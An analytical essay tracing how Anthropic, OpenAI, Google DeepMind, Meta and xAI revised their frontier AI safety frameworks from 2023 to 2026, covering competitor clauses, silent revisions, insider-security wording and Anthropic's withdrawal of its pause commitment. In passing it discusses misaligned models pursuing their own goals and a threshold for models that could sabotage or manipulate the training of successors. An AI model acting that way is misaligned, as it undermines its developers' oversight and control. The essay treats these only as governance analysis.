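Anthropic built version 1.0 of the RSP around AI Safety Levels (ASLs), a scale modelled on the biosafety levels for handling dangerous germs. Claude 2, its best model at the time, was at ASL-2. A model would reach ASL-3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse, or if it showed early signs of being able to copy itself and operate without human help. Anthropic (2023) promised to pause training before a model became too capable for the security protecting it, and not to release an ASL-3 model until thorough testing by experts found no risk of catastrophe. It expected these promises to become "difficult, binding constraints" within a year or two.

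It also promised to manage its plans and finances so that it could afford a pause. This made the main promise easier to keep. In the invented example of the developer that loses 10 by pausing, money set aside in advance reduces that loss.

Anthropic's board could change the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, and the company expected most changes to be small. It made an exception for "a situation of extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor (a rogue state, for example) developing AI so recklessly that it would soon cause a global catastrophe unless stopped, where AI would help to stop it. Anthropic could then envisage "a substantial loosening of these restrictions". It would act only in consultation with governments and would argue its case publicly as far as possible.

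A commercial rival with mediocre safeguards would fall far short of this description. In a footnote about how it measured danger, Anthropic also rejected the argument that its models could acceptably pose a catastrophic risk because another company's did. It compared each model with a baseline of other resources, such as search engines and textbooks, and accepted that the baseline could move. If defences against biological attack improved, for example, a model might return from ASL-3 to ASL-2. But Anthropic excluded other companies' language models from the baseline, because including them could start a "race to the bottom".

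### From a rogue state to a competitor

Anthropic changed part of this thirteen months later. Version 2.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) has a competitor clause in a footnote to the paragraph on policy changes. The clause applies if another developer passes a capability threshold, or is on track to pass one imminently, without safeguards equivalent to Anthropic's, and so poses a serious risk to the world. In that case Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards", because its own model would add only a little to the risk.

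The 2024 exception no longer requires the other developer to be a bad actor or the danger to be an imminent global catastrophe. The reason for loosening the rules also changed. In 2023 it was that Anthropic's AI could help prevent the disaster, and in 2024 it was that Anthropic's AI would not make the disaster much more likely. The newer reason is an argument from marginal risk, the risk a model adds to what other developers' models already create, and it is close to the argument Anthropic had ruled out a year earlier.

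The reversal was partial. Anthropic still defined its weapons threshold against what people could do with the online resources available in 2023. A rival's progress could therefore reduce the safeguards Anthropic had to apply once a model crossed the threshold, but could not raise the threshold itself.

Anthropic also changed the duties attached to the exception. It dropped the requirement to consult governments. Instead it would acknowledge the overall level of risk from AI systems, including its own, and "invest significantly" in persuading the US government to regulate. Lobbying for a law might do more good than consultation, but consultation lets officials object before Anthropic acts. Because the footnote belongs to the paragraph on policy changes, the board would presumably still have to approve any lowering of safeguards, in consultation with the Trust. Neither version set a minimum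 level of safeguards. This omission matters more in the 2024 version because its trigger, a careless competitor, is much more likely than the earlier one, a rogue state about to destroy the world.

Anthropic described version 2.0 as "more flexible and nuanced" and said that it maintained the commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. Its changelog, which covers the changes Anthropic considered most notable, omits the new competitor clause and the removal of the promise to manage its finances for a pause. Version 2.0 replaced that promise with an undertaking to "set expectations with internal stakeholders" that pauses might happen. Both omitted changes are silent revisions, meaning material changes that the developer's own account of the revision does not identify. Readers could still find them by comparing the two versions, which were both public.

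Anthropic also tightened the policy in several places. It now had to make the case that a model was far enough from each threshold, or treat the model as having crossed it. It committed to an outside review of its procedures about once a year and to letting staff report violations anonymously. Five months after the scandal over OpenAI's exit agreements, it promised not to use non-disparagement terms to stop anyone from raising safety concerns about Anthropic.

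### Four missed requirements

Along with version 2.0, Anthropic published a review of how well it had followed version 1.0. The review is on Anthropic's page of policy updates, which lists four shortfalls (Anthropic, 2026).

Under version 1.0 of its safety framework, Anthropic tested a model every three months and after every fourfold increase in "effective compute", a measure of training that counts better methods as well as more processing. It aimed to set the tests to give a warning while the model was still a factor of six below the dangerous level. A model that fell just short of triggering the warning could grow fourfold by the next test and still be below the dangerous level by a factor of 6/4, or 1.5. This buffer made it reasonable to continue training between tests.

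Anthropic completed its most recent round of tests three days late. In the same round it replaced the placeholder tasks its policy had named for measuring autonomy, although on one reading it should have updated the policy first. Some tests omitted basic elicitation techniques, such as prompting the model to reason in steps and taking the best of several attempts. Without these techniques, a model can look less capable than it is. In one area of risk, Anthropic had not designed its tests to establish the sixfold buffer.

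Anthropic judged that none of this had created more than minimal risk. It also concluded that its policies needed more flexibility, which it added in the new text.

| Rule in version 1.0 | What Anthropic disclosed | Rule in version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Test every three months | Tests finished three days late | Test after six months of accumulated improvements |
| Use named placeholder tasks for autonomy | Changed the tasks without updating the policy | No prespecified tests; make a case from the evidence |
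| Use the best known elicitation techniques | Some tests lacked basic techniques | Match what a realistic attacker could do |
| Keep a sixfold buffer | One area's tests could not show it | Give informal estimates of future progress |

These changes have reasonable explanations. Anthropic said the three-month schedule had led teams to test often rather than well. It also found that its most accurate tests changed too frequently for the board to approve each one in advance. It loosened its elicitation requirement, but it also began tracking the gaps and kept a demanding general standard.

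The three-day delay hardly matters, though doubling the interval was a large change to make in response. The buffer is more troubling. Anthropic had promised to keep a margin that it then found it could not measure. It could have trained more cautiously until it could measure the margin, but instead it removed the number and relied on observation and rough prediction. Anthropic may have been right that capabilities were growing smoothly enough for this to be safe, but the sixfold buffer was meant to protect against that judgement being wrong.

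Anthropic deserves some credit for the review. Outsiders would have struggled to discover a missing prompting technique or a three-day delay, and a company that receives only criticism for admitting such problems has little reason to admit others.

### Which insiders count

In March 2025 Anthropic published version 2.1 of its Responsible Scaling Policy and dropped another early promise. It had said it would define the ASL-4 tests before training any ASL-3 model, so that it would always know what the next danger looked like. It now thought this added needless complexity, because dangerous capabilities don't arrive in neat levels, and it promised instead to reconsider all its thresholds at each upgrade. It disclosed the change in the changelog. It also partly kept the old promise by adding a threshold for models that could substantially help a state's weapons programme.

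Version 2.2, dated 14 May 2025, changed one footnote about security. To meet the ASL-3 security standard, Anthropic had to be "highly protected" against most attempts to steal a model's weights. The attackers it had to plan for included criminal groups, terrorists, corporate spies and its own employees. In version 1.0 Anthropic had also promised that states could not steal the weights without significant expense, but in version 2.0 it excluded state programmes that specifically targeted it.

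Version 2.0 required Anthropic to mitigate "most insider risk" and excluded only highly sophisticated employees working for a state. Version 2.2 also excluded everyone compromised by a state and all sophisticated insiders. It defined "sophisticated" by access rather than skill. The term covered any insider who had lasting access to systems that process model weights, or who could request temporary access to them. The standard therefore did not cover an ordinary engineer who had the right permissions and was not working for a foreign state, although such engineers are the best placed to take the weights. An employee who can request access but does not currently have it seems to fit the definitions of both a basic and a sophisticated insider, so it is unclear whether the standard covers that person.

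Anthropic justified the change by arguing that the standard at this level was mainly meant to address the threat of amateurs using a model to build weapons. In its analysis, that threat involves many people having access to an unguarded model, and a spy who steals the weights for a single government does not give many people access. This argument is reasonable for spies but weaker for a disgruntled employee, who might sell the weights or post them online.

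The change to the footnote, which Anthropic called a "minor revision", drew attention because it narrowed the security standard eight days before Anthropic first claimed to meet it. Crouse (2025), in *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules*, dates the announcement of Anthropic's ASL-3 protections to 22 May. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) presents Claude Opus 4 as the first model released under them.

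Anthropic may have found that it could not satisfy the old wording in time, or documenting its safeguards may have shown that the wording was vague. No public evidence confirms either explanation. In non-binding plans from October 2024, Anthropic had described strict controls on the same employees, such as allowing only temporary access, with a written justification and a colleague's approval. It may well have put these controls in place. Under the new footnote, Anthropic would not be in breach of its policy if such controls proved too weak to stop those employees.

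The framework also constrained Anthropic in this release. Anthropic had not determined that Claude Opus 4 needed ASL-3 protection, but it applied that standard because its rule was to do so whenever it could not show that a model was far enough below the threshold. It also disclosed the footnote revision, describing it in the changelog and publishing a redline, a marked-up copy showing every textual change.

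### OpenAI's four conditions

OpenAI called its first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, a Beta and replaced it on 15 April 2025. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), version 2, lists twelve key changes in an appendix. One, listed as a clarification of OpenAI's "focus on marginal risk", is a new section on what the company may do if another developer has a dangerous model.

Version 2 has two capability thresholds, High and Critical. A model reaches High if it significantly strengthens an existing route to severe harm, such as by helping a novice make a known biological weapon, and Critical if it opens a route with no precedent. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The company must have sufficient safeguards before it releases a High model, and even during the development of a Critical one.

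The competitor clause lets OpenAI lower the safeguards it requires if another company develops or releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first meet four conditions.

OpenAI must first "rigorously confirm" that a rival has developed such a system. OpenAI was stricter here than Anthropic, which could act on a prediction. However, only OpenAI does the confirming, and a rival's unreleased model is hard to inspect from outside. OpenAI's accompanying announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), mentions only a rival that "releases" such a system, but under the framework itself, developing one is enough.

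OpenAI must also acknowledge publicly that it is making an adjustment. This is a constraint, because an executive who wants to relax a safeguard has to be willing to defend the decision in the press. The acknowledgment would also let staff and legislators react, although OpenAI did not commit to waiting for their response.

The next condition is OpenAI's own assessment that the change does not "meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm". OpenAI gives no numerical threshold for "meaningfully". The added risk depends heavily on how available the other company's unguarded model already is. If everyone who would misuse that model already has it, a second one may add very little risk, but if it is still in the laboratory, OpenAI's release could cause the harm.

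Finally, OpenAI must keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's and share information to support that claim. This is the best feature of OpenAI's clause, and Anthropic's contained nothing like it. Its weakness is that the standard depends on the other developer's safeguards. If those would stop 20 per cent of determined attackers, OpenAI could in principle comply by stopping 21 per cent.

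As elsewhere in the framework, the chief executive or a designee makes the final decision, which the board can reverse. OpenAI's leadership appoints the members of the internal Safety Advisory Group for one-year terms. The framework specifies that this group cannot "filibuster", meaning that leadership can decide without it.

The four conditions do not apply when the advisory group judges whether safeguards are sufficient for an ordinary release. At that stage the group considers, among other things, the baseline risk from other companies' deployed models. OpenAI could therefore find safeguards sufficient partly because a rival's model is already available, without lowering a requirement or having to announce an adjustment. It promises to publish its reasoning for major deployments, which might reveal the comparison, but it may summarise or redact what it publishes. A company that wanted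 to avoid attention would have little reason to use the formal clause.

### Derived models and persuasion

OpenAI made another exception in a footnote about models derived from existing ones. Developers often distil a model (train a smaller one to imitate it), fine-tune it (train it further for a particular purpose) or quantise it (store its weights with less numerical precision so that it costs less to run). If OpenAI has already found that the original model is below High capability, models made from it in these ways "will ordinarily not require additional safety measures", unless there is reason to believe that capability has increased significantly.

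The exception is sensible for quantised models, since reducing precision is unlikely to make a model more capable. It also suits OpenAI's more frequent releases, which the company gave as one reason for the new version. Fine-tuning is a harder case, because its purpose is to make a model better at something. OpenAI recognised this elsewhere in the same document, where it treats letting customers fine-tune a model as a change that can require a new assessment. The framework still applies to a derived model with an unexpectedly large gain in capability, but testing is the most reliable way to notice such a gain, and the footnote removes the usual occasion for a test. OpenAI did not mention the footnote in the change log or the announcement.

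OpenAI was much more open about its decision to stop tracking persuasion. In the Beta, it had tracked its models' ability to change people's minds alongside their ability to help with weapons or cyberattacks. In version 2, it tracked a capability only if the resulting harm was plausible, measurable, severe, "net new", and either immediate or impossible to remedy. It decided that persuasion did not qualify, and that it would rely instead on its rules for model behaviour, a ban on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of misuse. OpenAI argued that many of the problems of AI persuasion need society-wide solutions.

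OpenAI's decision to remove the persuasion threshold follows from its definition of severe harm, since a manipulated election does not kill thousands of people at once. But a threshold requires a developer to have safeguards before release, whereas an investigation of misuse begins after release. Without a threshold for persuasion, the framework could no longer require OpenAI to delay a model because it was too persuasive.

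Some of the other changes are arguably improvements. Under the Beta, OpenAI had checked its safeguards by rerunning the capability tests with the safeguards switched on. It now called that approach flawed and promised to examine each safeguard more fully. It also made AI self-improvement a separate tracked category. However, it moved nuclear and radiological weapons to a list of research topics and gave safety drills lower priority.

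### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Google DeepMind had published an even looser condition two months before OpenAI. In the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, it wrote that its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. This condition can apply even if no rival has built a dangerous model. The rationale is that some precautions protect society only if everyone takes them. That is true of securing model weights, for example, since a thief will go to the least secure company. But a developer can always find some company that has not adopted similar protocols, so the condition could excuse almost any departure from its own.

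Meta built the comparison with competitors into its risk threshold. It treats a model as critical only if the model would uniquely enable a catastrophic scenario. If a competitor has already released something equally capable, Meta's model may no longer be unique, in which case the threshold would not apply and Meta would not need an exit clause. OpenAI acknowledged that Meta's framework had influenced its own criteria, but it defined "net new" by comparison with tools available without frontier AI. Under that definition, a harm can still count as net new even if a rival's latest model already enables it.

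xAI's limit of fewer than 1 in 20 answered queries is a fixed number, and nothing a competitor does can change the result of the test. For the same reason the rule offers no relief in the situation where a pause would achieve nothing, so xAI would have to revise the number or break its word.

The clauses that refer to other developers' conduct compare as follows.

| Text | Trigger | Who decides | Disclosure duty | Lower limit on safeguards |
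|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, RSP 1.0 (September 2023) | Extreme emergency, such as a rogue state about to cause a global catastrophe | Board, after consulting the Trust and governments | Argue the case publicly as far as possible | None |
| Anthropic, RSP 2.0 to 2.2 (October 2024 to May 2025) | A developer passes a threshold, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards | Board, on a proposal from the chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer, consulting the Trust | Acknowledge the overall risk from AI, including its own | None |
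| OpenAI, version 2, competitor clause (April 2025) | A developer has developed or released a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards | Chief executive or designee; board can reverse | Announce the adjustment and support the claim to be safer than the rival | Above the rival's level |
| OpenAI, version 2, ordinary release | Other companies have deployed models past a threshold | Chief executive or designee; board can reverse | General duty to publish reasoning for major releases | Remaining risk "sufficiently" minimised |
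| Google DeepMind (February 2025) | Other developers do not adopt similar protocols | Google DeepMind | None attached | None attached |

### Has anyone used one?

No developer is known to have formally invoked a competitor clause. Anthropic lists its policy updates since October 2024, and none describes lowering a safeguard because of a rival. OpenAI would have had to publicly acknowledge using its clause, and no such acknowledgement has come to light.

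Not using a clause that relaxes safeguards is weaker evidence of restraint than it seems, because for most of this period neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was yet required to apply those safeguards. Every Anthropic model before Claude Opus 4 was at the baseline level, and OpenAI wrote in April 2025 that even its most advanced models were not yet capable of posing severe risks in areas such as biology, with or without safeguards.

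Anthropic met its first demanding standard after narrowing it. Rewriting a footnote was much easier than invoking the clause, because it required no claim about a competitor and no campaign for regulation. In February 2026, Anthropic again changed the text, this time rewriting the whole policy to withdraw its commitment to pause. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect that July, still addresses competitors in an appendix on commitments related to them.

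### Two companies and one clause

These clauses can be defended as honest. A company that knows it would not hold back while a reckless rival released the same capability should say so beforehand, when researchers are deciding whether to join and legislators are deciding whether to act. Promising an unconditional pause that it does not expect to keep would mislead them. A published clause also gives outsiders something to check, and the full safeguards remain in force unless the company invokes it.

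One objection to these clauses is that several companies have them, and each can treat the others as its trigger. This could happen without anyone lying. In a hypothetical case, two companies, North and South, each have a model over the threshold and inadequate safeguards. If neither releases its model, the yearly chance of a catastrophic attack does not change. The first release raises it by 4 percentage points, and the second adds only 1 more, because most would-be attackers already have what they need.

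North believes that South is about to release. If so, North's own release adds 1 point to the chance of an attack, which North can fairly call a small increment. South reasons the same way about North. Both release, and the chance rises by 5 points. Each company takes responsibility for 1 point, and neither takes responsibility for the other 3. Each correctly predicted that the other would release, but if both had waited, they would have avoided the whole increase.

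Anthropic's 2024 wording permits this reasoning because it covers a rival that is merely on track to pass a threshold. OpenAI's wording should prevent it. North could say that South has "developed" a dangerous system, since South's model exists, but North would also have to show that its own release did not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It could not honestly show this while South has released nothing, because its release would add 4 points rather than 1.

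Suppose that North has Anthropic's clause and South has OpenAI's. North releases first, based on its prediction. South confirms that North has released, calculates that its own release would add only 1 point, and follows. One clause that lets a company act on a forecast is enough to free both companies to release, however carefully the other has written its own clause.

The lower limit matters in a similar way. Suppose both companies had promised safeguards at level 80 on some scale. If North, which has no limit, drops to 40, South, which promised to stay above its rival, may drop to 41. If North had made the same promise, it could not have dropped below South, and the two could not have led each other to lower their safeguards. A third company with no framework could still lead both to drop to just above its own level.

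The bad result is not inevitable. If North expects South to wait, North counts 4 points against its own release instead of 1, which gives it a much stronger reason to wait too. When Anthropic published the first RSP, it hoped for something like this, a "race to the top" in which other developers would adopt the same standard and compete to solve the safety problems in their way. That hope relies on each company expecting the others to hold back, and a company that adopts a competitor clause tells the others that it might not.

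The defence is therefore right about honesty but incomplete, because an unused clause can still change what rivals expect. Some exception is still justified, since a pause can be pointless once a rival has released the same capability. That reason supports a clause that applies only after an actual release, requires an outsider to confirm it, and sets a fixed minimum for safeguards. OpenAI's version comes closest, but it lets OpenAI do the confirming and lets the minimum depend on the safeguards of its least careful competitor.

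## February 2026: Anthropic withdraws its commitment to pause

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause, which its competitor clause had already qualified. Under version 3.0 of its RSP, which it called a comprehensive rewrite, Anthropic no longer commits to stop training or releasing models whenever its safeguards fall short.

The new policy has two parts, a plan that Anthropic expects to carry out whatever its competitors do and a more demanding set of recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic hopes to persuade other developers and governments to adopt the recommendations but says it cannot commit to following them on its own. Much of what it once required of itself at higher levels of danger is now a recommendation.

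### The old and new requirements

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, in force until that day, opened by describing "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. If a model turned out to need ASL-3 safeguards that were not ready, Anthropic could try to reduce the interim risk to an acceptable level by other means before halting.

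The table compares the main requirements. SL4 is a level on a security scale from RAND, an American research organisation. Williams and Freund of GovAI, an AI policy research organisation, equate SL4 with Anthropic's old ASL-4 security standard in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* (2026). That standard would have protected a model's weights from theft by states.

| Subject | Version 2.2 | Version 3.0: Anthropic's own plan | Version 3.0: recommendation for the industry |
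|---|---|---|---|
| Pause | No training or release without safeguards that keep risk acceptable | Delay only in certain competitive situations | A strong argument for safety at each threshold |
| Helping amateurs make known chemical or biological weapons | ASL-3 protections | ASL-3 protections or better | Individuals and small teams not significantly more likely to cause catastrophe |
| Helping expert teams make far worse weapons | ASL-4 expected, for help to state programmes | Protections of ASL-3 strength over a wider range of uses | Protection against well-resourced attackers, probably SL4 |
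| Automating an entry-level researcher (AI R&D-4) | ASL-3 security and an "affirmative case" on misaligned models | Threshold removed | Threshold removed |
| Dramatically accelerating AI research (AI R&D-5) | At least ASL-4 security; affirmative case expected | Security research, monitoring, alignment tests and reviewed Risk Reports | A strong argument covering states, insiders and the models' own goals; probably SL4 |

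Anthropic's firmest remaining promise that doesn't depend on its rivals is to keep its ASL-3 protections at least as strong as they are, though it may change the details. These protections include classifiers (separate models that block dangerous requests and answers), access controls, rewards for outsiders who find weaknesses, and measures against theft. Williams and Freund conclude that Anthropic lowered none of its existing safeguards and weakened only its promises about future ones. But the models that would have needed those future safeguards could arrive soon. According to Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance of crossing the old policy's higher thresholds within two years.

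The affirmative case was a written argument that Anthropic had identified the main risks from models pursuing their own goals and reduced those risks to acceptable levels. Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the AI R&D-4 threshold, which would have required an affirmative case. It added that ruling the threshold out was becoming harder and depended on judgements "more subjective than we would like".

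Crossing the threshold would not in itself have forced a pause, although removing it a fortnight later looks suspicious. Once across, Anthropic would have needed ASL-3 security, which it already claimed to have, and the affirmative case. It had also begun to write reports on the risk of sabotage by its newest models instead of relying on its finding that they fell below the threshold. In version 3.0 it added a sabotage threshold for AI systems that people rely on heavily and that could, for example, manipulate the training of their successors. Anthropic expects to be able to argue convincingly that its models will not do this, but it no longer promises to make that argument.

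Williams and Freund also noticed that Anthropic had removed nuclear and radiological weapons from its list of risks, as well as cyber operations, which it had previously committed only to monitor. Anthropic did not explain the removals. Its policy page links to a redline for version 2.2 and for each update from 3.1 to 3.3, but not for 3.0. The changelog entry for 3.0 refers readers to the announcement for a summary instead of listing the changes.

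### The Roadmap and the Risk Reports

In place of the old requirements for future models, Anthropic introduced two kinds of document.

The Frontier Safety Roadmap sets goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy. One goal is to find weaknesses in Anthropic's safeguards more effectively than the hundreds of outsiders in its reward programme. Another is to keep central records of all critical development work and use AI to search them for suspicious behaviour by employees or models. Anthropic calls these public goals rather than "hard commitments". It promises to grade its own progress and to try not to lower a goal simply because it cannot reach it.

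By 2 April Anthropic had reported meeting two goals, which were to launch a set of ambitious security research projects and to complete an internal report on data retention. This was quick, but launching a project is much easier than securing a model. Anthropic replaced the first goal with more detailed ones.

Anthropic must publish a Risk Report every three to six months, covering all its public models and any internal model that poses significantly more risk than those. Williams and Freund know of no other leading developer that gives such a structured explanation of its decisions to proceed. Anthropic has also committed to saying when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if its marginal risk is small.

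If Anthropic uses marginal risk as part of its case for going ahead while the industry's overall risk is high, it must compare its safeguards with competitors', explain the benefits of continuing and describe its efforts to get governments to act. If the argument plays a major role, Anthropic's board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the report. This requires more disclosure than the old competitor clause did, but the argument was then an exception to a standing duty and is now an ordinary way to justify a decision.

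Anthropic mostly writes the goals, grades the results and chooses the redactions. It requires an outside review only if a report is significantly redacted and covers a "highly capable" model, one that could dramatically accelerate the work of top research teams. Karnofsky admits that this threshold should ideally be lower and attributes it partly to a lack of time. Anthropic had already begun trial reviews that the policy did not require.

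### When Anthropic would still delay

In an appendix to the new policy, Anthropic describes two situations in which it would delay development and release, both involving a highly capable model.

If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a highly capable model, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk. This duty ends when Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor that has a highly capable model, or will soon have one, can make such an argument and that its own safeguards are weaker than theirs, it will also delay until it matches them. This second duty does not apply if even one of those competitors cannot make the argument.

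It makes a weaker promise about individual safeguards. If a competitor adopts a significantly better one that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost, Anthropic will make "a significant effort" to match it, but won't necessarily delay anything in the meantime.

Suppose Anthropic has a model that doubles the pace of AI research but cannot yet protect the model's weights from states. If Anthropic is a full year ahead of its rivals, the old policy would have required it to pause, and the new one requires it to delay, at least while the lead lasts. If a careless rival is plainly about to catch up, the old policy's competitor clause would have allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards, and the new policy allows it to go ahead.

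The policies differ most when Anthropic cannot tell how close its rivals are or how careful they are. Version 2.2 required Anthropic to pause unless it could point to a dangerous rival, while version 3.0 allows it to continue unless it has good evidence about all its rivals. Karnofsky thinks such evidence is very hard to get, especially about models that companies use only internally, so this uncertainty is likely to be normal.

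Anthropic currently defines "highly capable" only by a model's effect on AI research. A model that helped an expert team design a new pathogen but did not greatly accelerate AI research would therefore not trigger either duty to delay.

### The case for withdrawing the promise

Anthropic's main argument is that a pause by one leading developer may not reduce the danger to the world, because that danger depends on what all of them do. If a careful company stops while others continue, the least careful companies set the pace, and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research and influence policy. The bottom row of the invented example shows this case, in which a pause prevents no harm. Anthropic concedes that the situation "has not yet arisen", but considered it likely enough to prepare for.

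It also argues that the safeguards it might need are beyond any single company. RAND's highest security level, SL5, is meant to stop priority operations by the world's most capable attackers. Anthropic quotes RAND's assessment that this is "currently not possible" and will probably require help from the national security community.

This evidence is weaker than it looks, because Anthropic also declined to promise SL4, which might be possible even if SL5 is not. Karnofsky's stronger argument is about time. He sees no plausible way to protect weights from state-backed thieves within about two years except by pausing, perhaps for years, or by restricting the company's work severely enough to have a similar effect. Anthropic had been more optimistic in May 2025, when it wrote in version 2.2 that its required safeguards were achievable with enough investment and planning. But it had not yet defined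 the ASL-4 standard, so it may have meant ASL-3.

The old policy also gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model was dangerous. Suppose its scientists thought a model was 60 per cent likely to have crossed a threshold, and crossing it would have meant stopping for two years. The company had to treat the model as having crossed unless it could rule that out, so everyone involved would have had a strong motive to conclude from the tests that it had not. In a Risk Report, the scientists can write that the chance is 60 per cent. Karnofsky said he would not have been excited to work on Risk Reports under the old rules, because their writers would constantly have needed to argue that a model was below its threshold or that its safeguards met the standard.

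Anthropic's experience with biology suggests that such borderline cases may be common. Its models pass most of the quick tests, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low. But passing these tests does not prove that the risk is high, and a long laboratory trial that Anthropic supported also gave ambiguous results. By the time such a study ends, more powerful models are available. In May 2025 Anthropic applied the ASL-3 safeguards despite this uncertainty, which suggests that a developer can manage the incentive to deny danger when the safeguards are practical. The incentive may be harder to manage if admitting the danger would mean a long pause.

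Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade other companies and governments to act. But it found that its own uncertainty weakened its public case, and that American politics had turned towards competitiveness and growth. It could have kept the old structure and defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 so that they were easy to comply with, but it thought this would defeat the purpose of the policy.

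Karnofsky credits the RSP with making Anthropic's defences against jailbreaks (attempts to trick a model into ignoring its safeguards) much stronger. Researchers had to develop the classifiers, engineers had to build them into every product, and other teams had to handle complaints from customers whose harmless requests were blocked. He doubts that all these teams would have cooperated without the RSP. He thinks it worked because the target was ambitious but achievable, whereas the requirements for the next thresholds were not close to achievable. He wants the greatest reduction in risk for each unit of "business pain", partly because very burdensome rules with modest benefits can discredit safety work.

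But the jailbreak defences were also required for releasing a model, and the new Roadmap's goals are not. Staff at Anthropic have debated whether the goals will be as effective. Karnofsky is fairly optimistic but calls it an open question. The jailbreak defences are the one clear success, and they fit both his explanation and the view that teams cooperate when a launch depends on it.

He doesn't rule out a unilateral pause. He has written privately about circumstances that might call for one, but has very little confidence that he could turn them into a reliable rule. He thinks a pause now would make Anthropic look "deluded and over-alarmist" and help its competitors raise money and recruit. He also thinks the leader of a race is the most credible party to propose ending it without a winner. This gives a company that wants regulation a reason to stay ahead, but the same argument would also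 justify racing indefinitely.

### A year of drafting

In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), Karnofsky takes "significant responsibility" for the change. He advised Anthropic after working with METR, then joined full-time in January 2025 to work mainly on the RSP. He began pushing for the rewrite the next month. He is married to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, so he also has a personal interest in the company.

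In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), thezvi (the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz) quotes a fuller chronology from Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee. Staff could read early discussion of a similar policy in January 2025, and drafts close to the final text circulated more widely for at least three months before publication. Thomas did not think the company had decided at any single moment that its old commitments were no longer firm. The board approved the change only "very recently", according to thezvi.

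This history shows that changing the policy took effort, and Karnofsky rejects the suggestion that Anthropic could revise it whenever it liked. But the obstacles were all inside the company, and the public did not know about them. Anthropic published versions 2.1 and 2.2 in March and May 2025, and in the second it repeated its commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards. By then, the person it had hired to work on the policy was trying to remove that commitment. The statement was not false, because the company had not yet agreed with him, but people who relied on it would have wanted to know what he was proposing.

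Those who spoke publicly for the company mostly supported the rewrite. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time magazine that stopping would not help anyone if competitors were "blazing ahead", and denied that the change was a U-turn. Sam Bowman, an Anthropic researcher, said the company had misjudged how favourable the political environment would be, which he found sad, but the new commitments still had some weight. Thomas considered version 3.0 a substantial improvement but had three significant complaints, which he did not specify. He felt something like grief for the spirit of version 1.0, with its crisp thresholds and concrete consequences.

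Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards research team at Anthropic, resigned earlier in February. Staff had been able to read the drafts for months, so he could have seen them, but no public evidence connects his resignation with the rewrite.

The announcement also came in the same week as a Pentagon ultimatum over Anthropic's restrictions on military use of its models, which raised the suspicion that Anthropic was loosening its policy to satisfy the government. Press reports included a denial that the two were linked, and the fact that drafting had taken a year supports the denial. The board approved the policy late, so the dispute could have affected the publication date, though nothing suggests that it did. The policy and the dispute also concern different subjects, because Anthropic regulates how customers use its models mainly through a separate usage policy. Even thezvi, a harsh critic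 of the rewrite, credits Anthropic with standing up for its beliefs against the Pentagon.

### What had Anthropic promised?

Karnofsky argues that Anthropic could always revise the RSP, and had always warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. He grants that it was easy to think the company had made commitments it could not back out of, and that Anthropic was responsible for this impression.

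The earlier texts support only part of his account. From the beginning, Anthropic reserved the right to revise the policy. But its warning about other developers dates from October 2024, and it originally made an exception only for an extreme emergency.

Anthropic made the opposite mistake in version 3.0, writing that the previous RSP had committed it to acceptable levels of risk "without regard to" whether other developers did the same. But that policy contained the competitor clause, which, according to Williams and Freund, made all its commitments conditional in principle. Anthropic thus described the old commitment as unconditional when explaining why it had to change the policy, while Karnofsky defended the change by saying the commitment had always been conditional.

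In version 1.0, Anthropic committed, in bold type, to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment" of new models if it could not meet its safety requirements. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* (2026) quotes Anthropic's milder public statement that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training". Time overstated the commitment when it reported that Anthropic had promised never to train a system unless it could guarantee adequate safety measures in advance, because the promise applied to models whose capabilities exceeded their safeguards.

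Employees often described the policy in stronger terms than these. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, says that Anthropic staff told him on more than a dozen occasions that the RSP bound the company to keep its commitments. Some also told him that they were ready to pause if they could not protect the models from state-backed hackers. His account rests on his memory of private conversations, but there is public evidence of the same attitude. In 2023, someone complained that the RSP did not make clear when Anthropic would pause. The Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger replied that the conditions were "very clear" and that the critic could not have read the policy.

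Hubinger has since argued that he was only describing where the lines were, not claiming that Anthropic would never move them. His comments, read literally, allow this interpretation. But he was answering someone who doubted that Anthropic would really stop, and he quoted the word "commit" to settle the matter. Thomas thinks critics have taken that exchange out of context, though he concedes that many employees, including himself, showed poor judgement by making the commitments sound far more ironclad than they were. Both he and Habryka exempt Karnofsky from this criticism, whose public writing had recommended escape clauses from the start.

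It also matters whether anyone relied on the promise. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who researches AI governance, argued that it had helped Anthropic recruit people worried about safety, dismiss critics and argue for voluntary measures when governments were more open to regulation. Thomas agreed that it had played some role in recruitment, though a smaller one than talk of not pushing the frontier of AI capabilities. He disputed the effect on regulation, saying the aim had been to test rules that governments could later make compulsory. Karnofsky has said he was surprised at how few specific examples he had seen of people basing important plans on the promise.

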